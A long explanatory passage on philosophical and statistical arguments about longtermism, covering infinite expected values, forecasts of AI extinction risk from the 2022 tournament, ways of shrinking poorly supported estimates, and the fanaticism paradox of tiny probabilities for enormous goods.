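Engineers can calculate expected values for a robot crossing a room because they measure the probabilities and the robot learns what its actions do by bumping into walls. Masrani argued that the method fails for the whole future because of the list of possible outcomes itself.

The set of possible futures is infinite, because there is one in which somebody suddenly shouts "1", another in which somebody shouts "2", and so on without end.

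He then asked what a probability over an infinite set could mean, using an example adapted from the physicist David Deutsch. In an infinite row of alternating white and black balls, half seem to be black, so the chance of drawing a black ball looks like 1/2. If the same balls are rearranged so that two black ones come before each white one, neither colour runs out, but the chance now looks like 2/3. Other arrangements make it 4/5 or 5/6. Dividing the number of black balls by the total gives infinity over infinity, which is undefined. If the black balls are futures in which some catastrophe destroys humanity, the probability of that catastrophe is undefined too.

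Masrani knew that mathematicians routinely assign probabilities to infinite sets, such as the set of points between 0 and 1. He said they can do so because they have a measure, a rule that fixes the size of each part relative to the whole, and that we have no such rule for possible futures. He told the forum that the draft was therefore comparing three lives saved by bednets with "NaN", the code a computer returns for "not a number".

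### Infinite sets with finite averages

The proof's error is in its argument about the balls. If the balls are numbered, the first can have a 1/2 probability of being drawn, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. These probabilities form a geometric distribution and add up to 1. If the even-numbered balls are black, the chance of drawing black is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, which is 1/3. Shuffling the balls doesn't change this chance, because each ball keeps its own probability, and positive numbers with a finite total have the same total in any order.

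Masrani's example does show, more narrowly, that nobody can give every ball in an infinite row the same probability. The probabilities would add up to infinity if each were above zero, and to zero if each were zero, rather than to one. Counting the cases and dividing, which works for dice, therefore fails here, but there are other ways to arrive at a probability.

The same distribution can describe humanity's lifespan. Suppose each century carries a 1% chance of extinction. The chance that century *n* is the last is then 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.01. There are infinitely many possible lifespans, but the expected lifespan is 1/0.01, or 100 centuries. With 10 billion people in each century, the expected number of future people is a trillion. The people who shout numbers don't change this result. The numbers they shout split each possible lifespan into infinitely many variants, but every variant contains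 the same number of people, and the variants' probabilities add up to the probability of that lifespan.

This calculation also addresses Masrani's argument that we should favour the present because tomorrow may not arrive. Humanity has only about a 14% chance of reaching the 200th century, so people living then already count for 14% of what they otherwise would. Greaves and MacAskill reject a different reason for favouring the present, that people matter less merely because they live later.

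### The St Petersburg game

An expected value can still fail to exist. In the St Petersburg game, an eighteenth-century puzzle, a casino tosses a coin until it lands heads. It pays £2 if that happens on the first toss, £4 on the second, £8 on the third, and so on, doubling with each further toss. The first outcome contributes 1/2 × £2 = £1 to the expected value, the second contributes 1/4 × £4 = £1, and every later outcome adds another £1. The total is infinite, although every prize is finite and the chance of winning more than £1,000 is only about one in 500.

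Whether the future resembles this game depends on whether population growth outweighs the risk of extinction. If the risk stays at 1% per century and the population grows by 2% a century for as long as humanity survives, the expected population in each century is 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098 times that of the century before, so the sum over all centuries grows without limit. With growth of 0.5%, the multiplier is about 0.995 and the sum is finite.

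A limit on the prizes makes the game's expected value finite. If the casino owns only £2⁴⁰, about £1.1 trillion, the first 40 outcomes contribute £1 each and all the longer runs together contribute another £1, so the game is worth £41. (Bounded utility, which limits value instead of prizes, has a similar effect.) Greaves and MacAskill's calculation is also limited. They consider a few scenarios, the largest with 10⁴⁵ lives, and a finite list of finite numbers always has an average. In *Thoughts on "A case against strong longtermism" (Masrani)*, Michael Aird (posting on the forum as MichaelA, 2021) pointed out that their paper never mentions infinity.

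However, the largest scenario dominates the average over possible futures, whereas the last few prizes barely affect the average payout of the casino's game. Doubling the casino's wealth adds only £1 to the value of the game, because the bigger prize is twice as large but half as likely. A person's credence in a larger future need not fall in proportion to its size.

If we were certain of physical limits on the future, its expected value would be finite, because a finite universe that lasts for a finite time can hold only so many people. One forum commenter added that a person could finish shouting only finitely many numbers before such a universe ended. Masrani replied that physical constraints come in later, when we assign impossible futures a probability of zero. But futures with zero probability add nothing to the expected value, so it would still be finite. Nobody can be certain of these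 limits, though. Someone who is 99% sure that physics limits the future, and assigns the other 1% to a St Petersburg game, still gets an infinite expected value.

### When the order of the sum matters

Masrani found a better example after publishing his essay. The Pasadena game, which philosophers devised in 2004, also uses a coin tossed until it lands heads, but the player wins if this takes an odd number of tosses and loses if it takes an even number. The stakes are set so that the contributions to the expected value are 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on. They add up to about 0.69 in that order, but to about 0.35 if two losses follow each gain. Other orders can give any total, so the game has no expected value. The example with the balls also relied on reordering, but here the argument works. A commenter on Masrani's *Proving too much* (2021) made the same correction, noting that an infinite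 set of futures is not a problem unless their values are infinite or undefined or their sum depends on its order.

The problem spreads to other choices. In *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)*, Masrani borrowed a philosophers' example about dinner. If you think there is any chance that someone will offer you the Pasadena game after you order pizza, ordering pizza has no expected value, and you cannot compare it with ordering Chinese food. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, the Oxford philosopher Hayden Wilkinson (2026) has since argued that the future itself may behave like the Pasadena game, so the problem could arise even if nobody ever offers the game.

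In Wilkinson's model, which he calls very speculative, people spread into space in separate clusters. The universe's expansion eventually carries the clusters so far apart that a disaster in one can't reach another, so extinction would require a separate disaster in each. Each cluster is at least as likely to found a new one as to die out. Larger futures are then less likely, but not by enough to keep the sum of their probability-weighted values finite. Since those futures could be happy or miserable, the calculation subtracts infinity from infinity. Wilkinson accepts that endless growth may be physically impossible, but he argues that we don't know this, and that any probability above zero for such a model leaves the whole future without an expected value.

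If he is right, the expected value of bednets is undefined too, because a child who survives malaria also affects who lives later. His argument is therefore no reason to prefer bednets. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a longtermist with a background in pure mathematics, had told Masrani in 2020 that a full comparison would compare NaN ("not a number") with NaN. Wilkinson proposes a stronger version of expected value theory that can rank such options, rather than concluding that choices about the future are meaningless.

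### What Masrani's critics said

Most of the replies on the forum said the argument proves too much. Max Daniel observed that his housemate might walk in at any minute and shout any number, so by Masrani's reasoning Daniel could not assign probabilities to how many guests would come to his Christmas party. Elliott Thornley made the same point with dice. Infinitely many things could happen while a die is in the air, but anyone offered a prize for rolling a 1 should choose a six-sided die over a twenty-sided one.

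Masrani answered that he could still assign probabilities to both the dice and the party guests, because he regards probability as a tool. We give each face of a die one chance in six because this is useful, and we may change the figure if the die lands in sand. On this view, only people who think rationality requires a probability for every claim must assign one to the Pasadena game. But if usefulness can justify a probability distribution over party guests, it can also justify one over the lifespan of humanity. Masrani accepted that a longtermist may assume such a distribution, provided she defends it with data or a physical theory.

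By then Masrani had already given up the strongest reading of his proof, that no measure over possible futures exists. When a commenter asked, he said he meant that we have no way to choose the right one, and that this was why the lack of data was central to his case. Cotton-Barratt had suspected this. He wrote that if we knew the universe was finite, the mathematical objection would vanish, but Masrani should be just as unhappy. He also thought that people should keep using expected values while philosophers work on the difficult cases, because expected values have worked well for small risks, such as those that seat belts guard against, and for the subjective probabilities that traders use.

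Masrani thought that longtermists could never find the data. He relied on Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, who argued that history depends on discoveries, which nobody can know in advance. Somebody in the year 1200 could not have thought of the internet, let alone given it a low probability. Daniel replied that climate policy also depends on future inventions, such as better batteries, and governments still plan for 2100. Similarly, an insurer can estimate how long clients will live without knowing what will kill them.

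Donors, however, have to predict what their own money will change. Aird, who found Masrani's essay weak, thought Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2020) contained one of the best arguments against longtermism. In a passage Aird quotes, Tarsney says he can predict roughly how many stars will exist in a billion years, but cannot affect the number. He can affect which photons cross some distant region in a billion years by pointing a laser at the sky, but this does not matter. Longtermists need to predict things that matter and that they can change, which is much harder.

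Zach Freitas-Groff, in *Expected Utility and the Case Against Strong Longtermism [Technical]*, addressed the complaint that the probabilities are themselves uncertain. He proposed averaging over them, so if you think a grant is equally likely to lower the risk by 0.002% or not at all, you can treat it as lowering the risk by 0.001%. He added that the best-known alternative may not defeat longtermism either. Under this rule, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, you judge each option by the least favourable probabilities you consider reasonable. Freitas-Groff expected the rule to favour preventing terrible futures, but that depends on which probabilities count as reasonable. If one reasonable view is that safety grants achieve nothing, and we ignore the long-run effects of bednets, the rule favours bednets. Both methods use expected values, so neither shows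 that those values exist.

### Could evidence count against longtermism?

Ben Chugg, who hosts a podcast with Masrani, made a related objection that does not rely on infinite sets. In *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress* (2020), he imagined one person who thinks AI safety work will lower existential risk by 5% and another who says 10⁻¹⁹%, and he thought no data could decide between them. Even if the lower estimate is right, he argued, a longtermist can assume more future people. With 10⁶⁴ of them, a figure Chugg attributed to Bostrom, a reduction of 10⁻¹⁹% is still worth 10⁴³ lives. He compared this reasoning to that of an astrologer who predicts struggle ahead and can never be wrong.

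Masrani offered the forum a sillier version, in which a war over blueberries in the year 254,012,412 causes infinite suffering. However low you set the war's probability, he can make the suffering large enough to justify spending your income on blueberry safety. This argument has the same structure as Pascal's mugging, though he doesn't call it that.

Fin Moorhouse, who co-hosts the podcast *Hear This Idea*, replied that the estimates are very uncertain but not arbitrary. He said they would have to fall if we learned that people could never settle space, and that predictions about the distant future of the Sun are scientific even though they also take a long time to check. Chugg answered that he did not expect such a discovery, because the laws of physics do not forbid space settlement. He added that published estimates of the future population ranged from 10¹⁵ to about 10⁶⁸, and offered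 one of his own, 10¹²⁴ + 3. Moorhouse pointed out that anyone who thinks people can eventually do whatever physics allows has a reason to expect a large future population.

Chugg's charge is too strong if the expected size of the future is modest. Suppose researchers found that humanity faces an unavoidable 10% risk of extinction each century from causes other than AI. The expected future would then be ten centuries, or 10¹¹ people. Under the 2019 draft's assumption about how effective grants are, $10,000 spent on AI safety would save ten lives, compared with three if spent on bednets. If the grants were a tenth as effective, the same money would save one life. Ordinary findings about extinction risk or the success of safety research could therefore reverse the ranking. Such findings could hardly reverse it under Greaves and MacAskill's later estimate of 10²⁴ people.

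Masrani's proof fails, but his complaint about the source of the numbers still stands. The figure for bednets comes from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that relies on field data, while the 0.001% reduction in risk in Greaves and MacAskill's draft is only a supposition. Cotton-Barratt noted that GiveWell's figures involve judgement too, and Chugg agreed that the difference is one of degree. The difference is still very large. An expected value can be calculated from any figure a longtermist supplies, so the reason for choosing one figure over another has to come from evidence about AI and safety research.

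## Are estimates of AI extinction risk too unreliable to multiply?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) doubted that anyone has such evidence. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they looked for a justification for the probabilities of human extinction from AI that people cite in policy debates, and found none.

Their claim is narrower than Barak's. He thought it futile to put numbers on far-off risks, whereas they largely accept that a person can give a probability to a unique event. They don't mind researchers or companies using such forecasts, but they object to governments using them. A government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% is not one. They wrote that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would take the number seriously without asking for the evidence.

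### No past cases and no theory

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to defend a probability to a sceptic. A forecaster can argue from past cases, deduce the probability from a theory, or ask people to trust a personal judgement.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, whom statisticians call the reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the answer by only 20% or so. It matters more in politics. When forecasters considered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, they could count it among failed negotiations or among the rarer cases of countries quitting international agreements. For extinction by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor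 replied that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know.

Theory can sometimes replace experience in estimating a risk. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Physicists can use data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide. This works because an asteroid strike is a purely physical event, whereas the future of AI depends on inventions and on what governments do. Some researchers have estimated when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much shakier than anything in the asteroid model, and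 it has no bearing on whether people would keep control of the AI.

That leaves subjective probabilities, which Narayanan and Kapoor called guesses. They cited the wide variation among these guesses as evidence that they are poor, using figures from what was at that point the most careful attempt to collect them.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 people. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons or other dangers, and the rest were "superforecasters", who had been unusually good at predicting short-term events, mostly in politics and economics. They worked through four stages, first alone and then in teams, and wrote out their reasons. The organisers offered prizes for explanations that helped others forecast better.

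The tournament's organisers couldn't reward accuracy about 2100, and nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. They therefore used reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted the other participants' forecasts, and those who predicted the others best received the highest scores.

One question was whether AI would drive humanity extinct or reduce it to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. The medians below are from a summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, and the quartiles are from Narayanan and Kapoor.

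| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts (29 people) | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters (88 people) | too close to 0 to read off the graph | 0.38% | 1% |

An expert at the upper quartile and a superforecaster at the lower quartile differ by a factor of at least 100, and the extremes are much further apart. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) analysed the estimates of all 163 people who answered the question. Seven of them, including six superforecasters, gave a probability of exactly zero. For the other 156, converting his annual figures to the whole period to 2100 gives 5th and 95th percentiles of roughly one in a million and 37%.

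The width of the spread doesn't simply measure ignorance, though. On Grilo's figures, the 95th percentile for AI is 489,000 times the 5th. For nuclear war the ratio is only about 5,800, which fits the idea that people know more about nuclear weapons. But it is about 66,500 for natural causes other than disease, which include asteroids, Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of a risk that scientists can calculate. Some of the disagreement must come from the difficulty of choosing between very small numbers, whatever the subject.

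Different views about when advanced AI will arrive could explain part of the gap between the groups, but most of the disagreement was about what it would do once it existed. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI cheap and capable enough to substitute fully for human labour, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times the superforecasters' figure. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because fewer people answered this survey.)

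*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither side moved the other much in four months of discussion, despite the prizes. The researchers thought this would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if people look for confirmation of their existing beliefs when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought sceptics and worried forecasters together to identify what they disagreed about. The two groups began about 20 percentage points apart on the probability of existential catastrophe. Answering one of the best short-term questions they found would be expected to close that gap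 by about one point.

The samples may also be unrepresentative. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that about half of the experts dropped out. People who already worry about extinction may be more willing to spend months discussing it. Narayanan and Kapoor suspected a similar bias among forecasters in general, but the 9% figure is weaker evidence of it among superforecasters.

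The commenters also pointed to a separate survey of the public. When the organisers asked for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, and gave examples of very unlikely events, the typical estimate fell by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute replied, in a personal capacity, that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible to this, though nobody had tested them.

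The organisers had foreseen some of these problems. A few months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that tournaments are badly suited to the subject, because feedback on accuracy is slow and short-term stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

### Did the more accurate forecasters worry less?

Narayanan and Kapoor thought that anyone who trusted these numbers at all should prefer the superforecasters', because earlier research had found that trained forecasters outperform specialists. The answers to some of the tournament's shorter-term questions have since made it possible to test this. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known.

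Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Across four measures of progress, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems went on to achieve, while the experts gave 24.6%. One measure was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6%.

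Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because both expected too much of green technology. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. Most importantly for the argument about extinction, accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how worried forecasters were about long-term risk.

This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's main point, since it means we can't yet tell from short-term records whom to believe. But it doesn't support their preference for the superforecasters' lower figures, and the results on the AI questions count slightly against that preference. All the extinction forecasts were also made before ChatGPT was released, so some participants may have changed their minds since.

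### How many questions would expose an exaggerator?

Narayanan and Kapoor went further and argued that a track record could never show that someone exaggerates small risks. They imagined a forecaster, F, who knows and reports the true probability of every event, and another, G, who does the same but reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so G departs from the truth on only one question in a hundred. They asked how many questions each forecaster must answer before F has a 95% chance of finishing with the better score.

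They considered two standard scoring methods. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

G's minimum forecast, ε, is 0.01. When an event's true probability is below ε, F's expected advantage is roughly ε on the log score and ε² on the Brier score. Such events are only a fraction ε of the total, so F's average advantage over all questions is about ε² (0.0001) on the log score and ε³ (0.000001) on the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a forecaster's score at about 0.1 per question, so after N questions luck typically shifts the average by √(0.1/N). Ignoring constant factors, this shift becomes as small as F's advantage only when N is about 1/ε⁴ (a hundred million questions) for the log score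 and 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) for the Brier score. They concluded that this kind of exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

Those enormous totals assume that F and G answer different questions. In that case, nearly all the luck in the calculation comes from events with true probabilities above 1%, on which the two would have given identical forecasts. If they answer the same questions, as people in a tournament usually do, their scores on those events cancel out, and the only luck left comes from the rare events.

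For the log score, F's average advantage per question is then about ε²/4, and the variance of the difference between the two scores is also about ε²/4. Ignoring constants, the standard error over N questions, √(ε²/4N), equals the average advantage when N is about 1/ε², or ten thousand. Keeping the constants and requiring 95% confidence raises N to about a hundred thousand. For the Brier score, N is roughly eighty thousand.

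A simple count confirms the order of magnitude. Among 100,000 shared questions, about 1,000 concern events with a true probability below 1%, with an average probability of 0.5%. F's forecasts imply that about five of these events will happen, while G's imply ten. If F is right, ten or more will happen by chance only about 3% of the time. An organiser could ask only these 1,000 questions and learn just as much.

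Asking a thousand well-chosen questions would be difficult but possible. The tournament had 38 answers, too few to detect G's exaggeration. Even a large enough test would show only that G exaggerates small risks in general. Someone who overrates the chance of coups and volcanic eruptions might still be right about AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier point about reference classes supports their case better than the arithmetic does. People who give very low figures face the same difficulty. To support an estimate of one in a million with a track record, a forecaster would need to have answered millions of such questions.

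Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that scoring rules encourage high estimates. Under the log score, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens, so an unsure forecaster might choose the top of the plausible range to avoid it. But the forecast with the best expected score is the average of the range. Somebody who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or one in a million should report about 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged this in a footnote, adding that the median might be closer to what people mean by a true belief. An expected value calculation needs the average, which is the forecast the scoring rule encourages.

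### Pascal's wager and a 1% risk

Narayanan and Kapoor brought up Pascal when discussing how a government would use the estimates. Governments often do very little with them, because people cite p(doom) mainly to show that some experts are worried. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology with a p(doom) of 15%, about a thousand times the level Narayanan and Kapoor would call optimistic.

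A government could instead use the numbers in a cost-benefit analysis based on expected value. They wrote that some people consider extinction unfathomably bad because it prevents all possible future lives. On that view, preventing extinction becomes everyone's top priority, however unlikely extinction is. They compared this reasoning to Pascal's wager and said it strongly influenced people in AI safety. Like the comparison by Richards and colleagues, this one is flawed because the longtermists' numbers are finite.

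They then left out future generations. About 8 billion people are alive today, so a 1% risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone means 80 million expected deaths. They thought a government that believed this figure would have to raise spending on AI risk by orders of magnitude and consider "draconian measures such as stopping AI development". They objected that no method supports the risk estimate, so a government might do something drastic because of a guess. They were not arguing that 1% is too small to matter, and they agreed that an estimate of 10% over a few decades would obviously make the issue a top priority for society.

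Unreliable estimates matter much more for this second calculation than for the first. If the risk is 0.01% rather than 1%, the expected deaths among living people fall from 80 million to 800,000, and a policy that looked essential may not be worth its cost. The longtermist calculation is less sensitive to the risk estimate. Even if we replace Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1% risk with one in a million, near the bottom of the tournament's range, AI safety still beats bednets by a factor of four on their restricted estimate of the future and by a factor of tens of billions on their main one. So a longtermist could accept almost everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about p(doom) and keep the same ranking of charities. That ranking still depends on the assumption about what the money achieves, which the tournament's extinction question did not cover.

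A government also needs to know how much a policy would change the risk. One reader of the essay pointed out that this is easier for asteroids, because we can estimate the danger if nobody does anything and then subtract the effect of deflecting them. AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable for customers who want products that do as they are told. So when someone forecasts a 1% risk, it is unclear what they assume about safety work, or how much of the 1% a new law would remove.

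### Shrinking a poorly supported estimate

Someone who distrusts an estimate can give it less weight without ignoring it. In 2011, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, proposed a way to do this. He treated a calculation of how much good a charity does as a noisy measurement, which donors should combine with what they already believed about charities in general.

When both the earlier belief and the measurement error follow bell curves, the formula is:

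adjusted value = (m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)

Here *m* is the value a donor expected beforehand, *s* is the spread of that expectation, *x* is the new estimate, and *e* is its likely error. The result is an average of *m* and *x* that gives more weight to whichever is more precise.

Suppose a donor expects a good charity to save three lives for every $10,000, give or take three. A careful field trial then finds that one charity saves nine, with a likely error of three. The two figures are equally precise, so the adjusted value is halfway between them, at six lives. Suppose another charity claims to save 10,000 lives for the same amount, which is what Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate implies for AI safety, and that the error could be as large as the claim. The adjusted value is then 3.0009 lives, barely above the donor's original expectation.

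Karnofsky applied this reasoning to Pascal's mugging. If the error grows in step with the claim, the formula adds about 9/*x* to the donor's original three lives, so the mugger's offer has less effect each time he raises it without improving his evidence. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, $10,000 saves a hundred trillion lives, and a claim of that size with an equally large error adds less than a trillionth of a life. Good evidence still makes a large claim count, since if the claim of 10,000 lives had a likely error of only one, the adjusted value would be about 9,000.

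The result depends heavily on the bell curve, which treats a charity thousands of times better than average as practically impossible. A donor might instead think in orders of magnitude, with a median expectation of three lives and a spread of a factor of ten. If the error in the AI estimates is a factor of 1,000, the same formula, applied to logarithms, turns the claim of 10,000 lives into a median estimate of about seven and the claim of a hundred trillion into about 67. The average, which expected value uses, is about eleven times higher in each case because the distribution has a long upper tail. The discount is still huge, but a bigger claim now raises the result. Whether Karnofsky's method defeats the longtermist calculation therefore depends on how rare extraordinarily effective charities are, and the records of ordinary charities provide little evidence about effects on the distant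 future.

Comparing many options creates a further problem, which the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse in 2006. If ten charities each save three lives, and an evaluator's unbiased estimates are typically off by one life in either direction, the highest of the ten estimates will average about 4.5. A donor who picks the top charity will usually be disappointed, because overestimated charities are more likely to rank first.

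The optimizer's curse is worse when some estimates are much less certain than others. If the typical error for one of the ten charities is 100 lives instead of one, that charity will come first about half the time, and when it does, its estimate will be about 80 lives too high on average. In Greaves and MacAskill's comparison of causes, AI safety came first but had the weakest evidence. It may really be the best cause, but the curse could produce the same result if it were not. The remedy is to shrink each estimate according to its uncertainty before comparing them, as Karnofsky's formula does.

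### Why ignorance doesn't justify a low number

Karnofsky's adjustment pulls an estimate towards what a person believed beforehand. It lowers p(doom) for someone who started with a figure below the estimate and raises it for someone who started with one above it. So a critic who says nobody knows the risk needs a separate reason for treating it as close to zero.

Averaging conflicting estimates makes it harder for the critic to reach a very low probability. Suppose you give a 90% chance to the view that the risk is one in a million and a 10% chance to the view that it is 12%, the upper quartile among the tournament's AI experts. Your overall probability is 1.2%, and almost all of it comes from the 12% view, which you think is probably wrong. To get below 0.01%, you would need to give that view less than one chance in 1,200. That takes considerable confidence, but Narayanan and Kapoor wrote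 that nobody can know whether even the superforecasters' estimates are far too high.

But the same averaging would let anyone raise our estimate by announcing a high probability of disaster. The imaginary forecast of an alien landing shouldn't raise our estimate to 8% just because we allow a one in ten chance that the forecasters know something. We can dismiss their forecast because they have given no reasons for it. Whether the AI experts deserve a weight of 10%, 1% or less depends on their arguments, so we can't settle the matter by averaging alone.

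Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI, so they left aside the ways forecasters might underestimate the danger. They recommended policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied that policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high, and asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be so sure that restricting AI would increase the danger when everything else about it was so uncertain. The reader has a point, because their test would also rule out fire insurance, which is a waste of money if the risk of fire is negligible.

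Defenders of forecasting add that nobody avoids estimating. An official who calls a risk "negligible" has also made a forecast, but in a word that people will interpret differently. Numbers also let people who disagree work out which future events would change their minds, and track whether opinion shifts as those events occur. The institute's study of sceptics and worried forecasters was discouraging, because it found little that would soon bring the two groups closer, but it could measure how little only because they gave numbers. People who give low estimates may still favour action. Hadshar reported that when the tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 between existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction was well below 1%.

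Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, agrees with the critics about the estimates but disagrees about what to do. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he accepts that nobody has a quantitative model of how science, society and politics will change together, so we cannot simulate AI risk as we can the climate. The only available estimates are subjective. He would trust a survey of AI researchers about as far as he trusts economists' long-term predictions. He thinks such surveys provide important information, because experts' intuitions draw on a great deal of knowledge, but are not enough on their own to decide policy.

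Bengio relies more on arguments that don't depend on a numerical estimate. People might build AI more capable than they are, and it might have dangerous goals, if only because somebody deliberately gave it some. Nobody has shown how to rule this out. Since the result could be extinction, he concludes that governments should invest in understanding the risk, measuring it better and reducing it, and should start soon because the technology could arrive earlier than expected.

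His argument still involves a judgement of probability. A person could tell an equally frightening story about an alien invasion, so he has to think that the steps in his own story are plausible enough to deserve attention, and he gives reasons for thinking so. That is enough to justify research, which costs little compared with what is at stake and could produce the evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor find missing. It is much less clear that the same reasoning could justify stopping AI development, because that would be enormously expensive and a government would need some idea of whether the risk was nearer 10% or one in a million.

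## Why do some philosophers defend betting on tiny chances of enormous goods?

Even if everyone agreed that a $10,000 donation had a one in ten billion chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, a critic could still think the donor foolish. Better evidence would therefore not answer the charge of fanaticism. Several philosophers have replied that anyone who refuses all such bets has to accept something stranger than taking them.

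Most people accept such bets when the odds are less extreme. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2021) describes a woman with a slight cough who skips her mother's birthday party in case she gives her grandfather COVID-19. The cough is probably an allergy, in which case she has upset her mother for nothing, but staying away may still be right. Philosophers disagree about how far this reasoning extends as the chance shrinks and the stakes grow.

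### The devil's deals

The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2023) begin *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* with a person on her deathbed. God gives her a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, and she accepts. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Every trade multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the chance by a thousandth.

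| Trades | Happy years if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 6,905 | 10⁶⁹⁰⁵ | 0.1% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

After 50,000 trades, she predictably dies that night. Each trade multiplied her expected number of happy years by 9.99, so a person who maximises expected years would have taken them all. But the paradox arises for anyone who thinks each trade is good when it is offered, even if they do not maximise expected years.

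If each ticket is better than the one before, and a series of improvements adds up to an improvement, then the last ticket is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call this conclusion recklessness, and it is nearly the same as fanaticism. Someone offered these trades can avoid it by turning one down, but then she is timid, because she refuses a slight drop in probability however much the prize grows. Or she can accept that every trade is an improvement but deny that the last ticket is better than the first, which makes her preferences intransitive.

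The same argument works for any sure good and any standard for what counts as a slight drop in probability. Unless a person is timid by that standard, some bigger prize makes up for the first slight drop, and an even bigger one makes up for the next. Finitely many such drops bring the probability below any given level, so if her preferences are transitive, she must prefer the final gamble to the sure good.

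Beckstead and Thomas say little about intransitive preferences, although they think it would be fair to take them more seriously because of the paradox. The usual worry is that such preferences leave her open to exploitation: if she prefers each ticket to the one before but also prefers the first to the last, the devil can repeatedly charge her a small fee to swap the last ticket for the first and start again, and she will pay it every time.

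### What it costs to refuse a trade

Refusing a trade at some point sounds sensible when the ticket already promises a billion happy years, so Beckstead and Thomas give a case in which the original prize is unlikely anyway. A raffle ticket has a 10% chance of winning, and if it wins, a machine saves 1,000 lives. A new design would save 10,000, but 1% of the time it fails and saves only 999. Compared with the old machine, it offers a 9.9% chance of saving 9,000 more people and a 0.1% chance of saving one fewer. The next design saves 100,000, or 998 when it fails. After 1,000 redesigns, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people, or nobody when it fails.

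Each redesign looks like an obvious improvement, but together they lower the chance of saving anyone from 10% to 9.9%. A timid person will sometimes refuse a drop that small, whatever she gets in return. When she does, she has to reject at least one of the redesigns. If her reason is that value has a ceiling, she has to say that saving ten times as many people matters less than losing one life, even though the gain is 99 times as likely as the loss.

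Timid choices can also depend on people in other galaxies. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a million happy people will exist in a distant galaxy, whatever we do. We have two options here:

- creating a million people with a probability of a trillionth of 1%, in a case where the distant people don't exist;
- creating a trillion times as many with a probability of 1%, in exactly the cases where the distant people do exist.

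The larger population looks far better, since it is also a trillion times more likely. But when we include the distant people, the smaller project has a 1.000000000001% chance of leading to a universe with a million people, and the larger project has a 1% chance of leading to a universe with a quintillion people. Choosing the larger project again means accepting a slightly lower probability of a much bigger prize, and for some numbers like these a timid person must refuse. She would happily choose the larger project if the other galaxy were certain to be empty.

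### What it costs to accept them all

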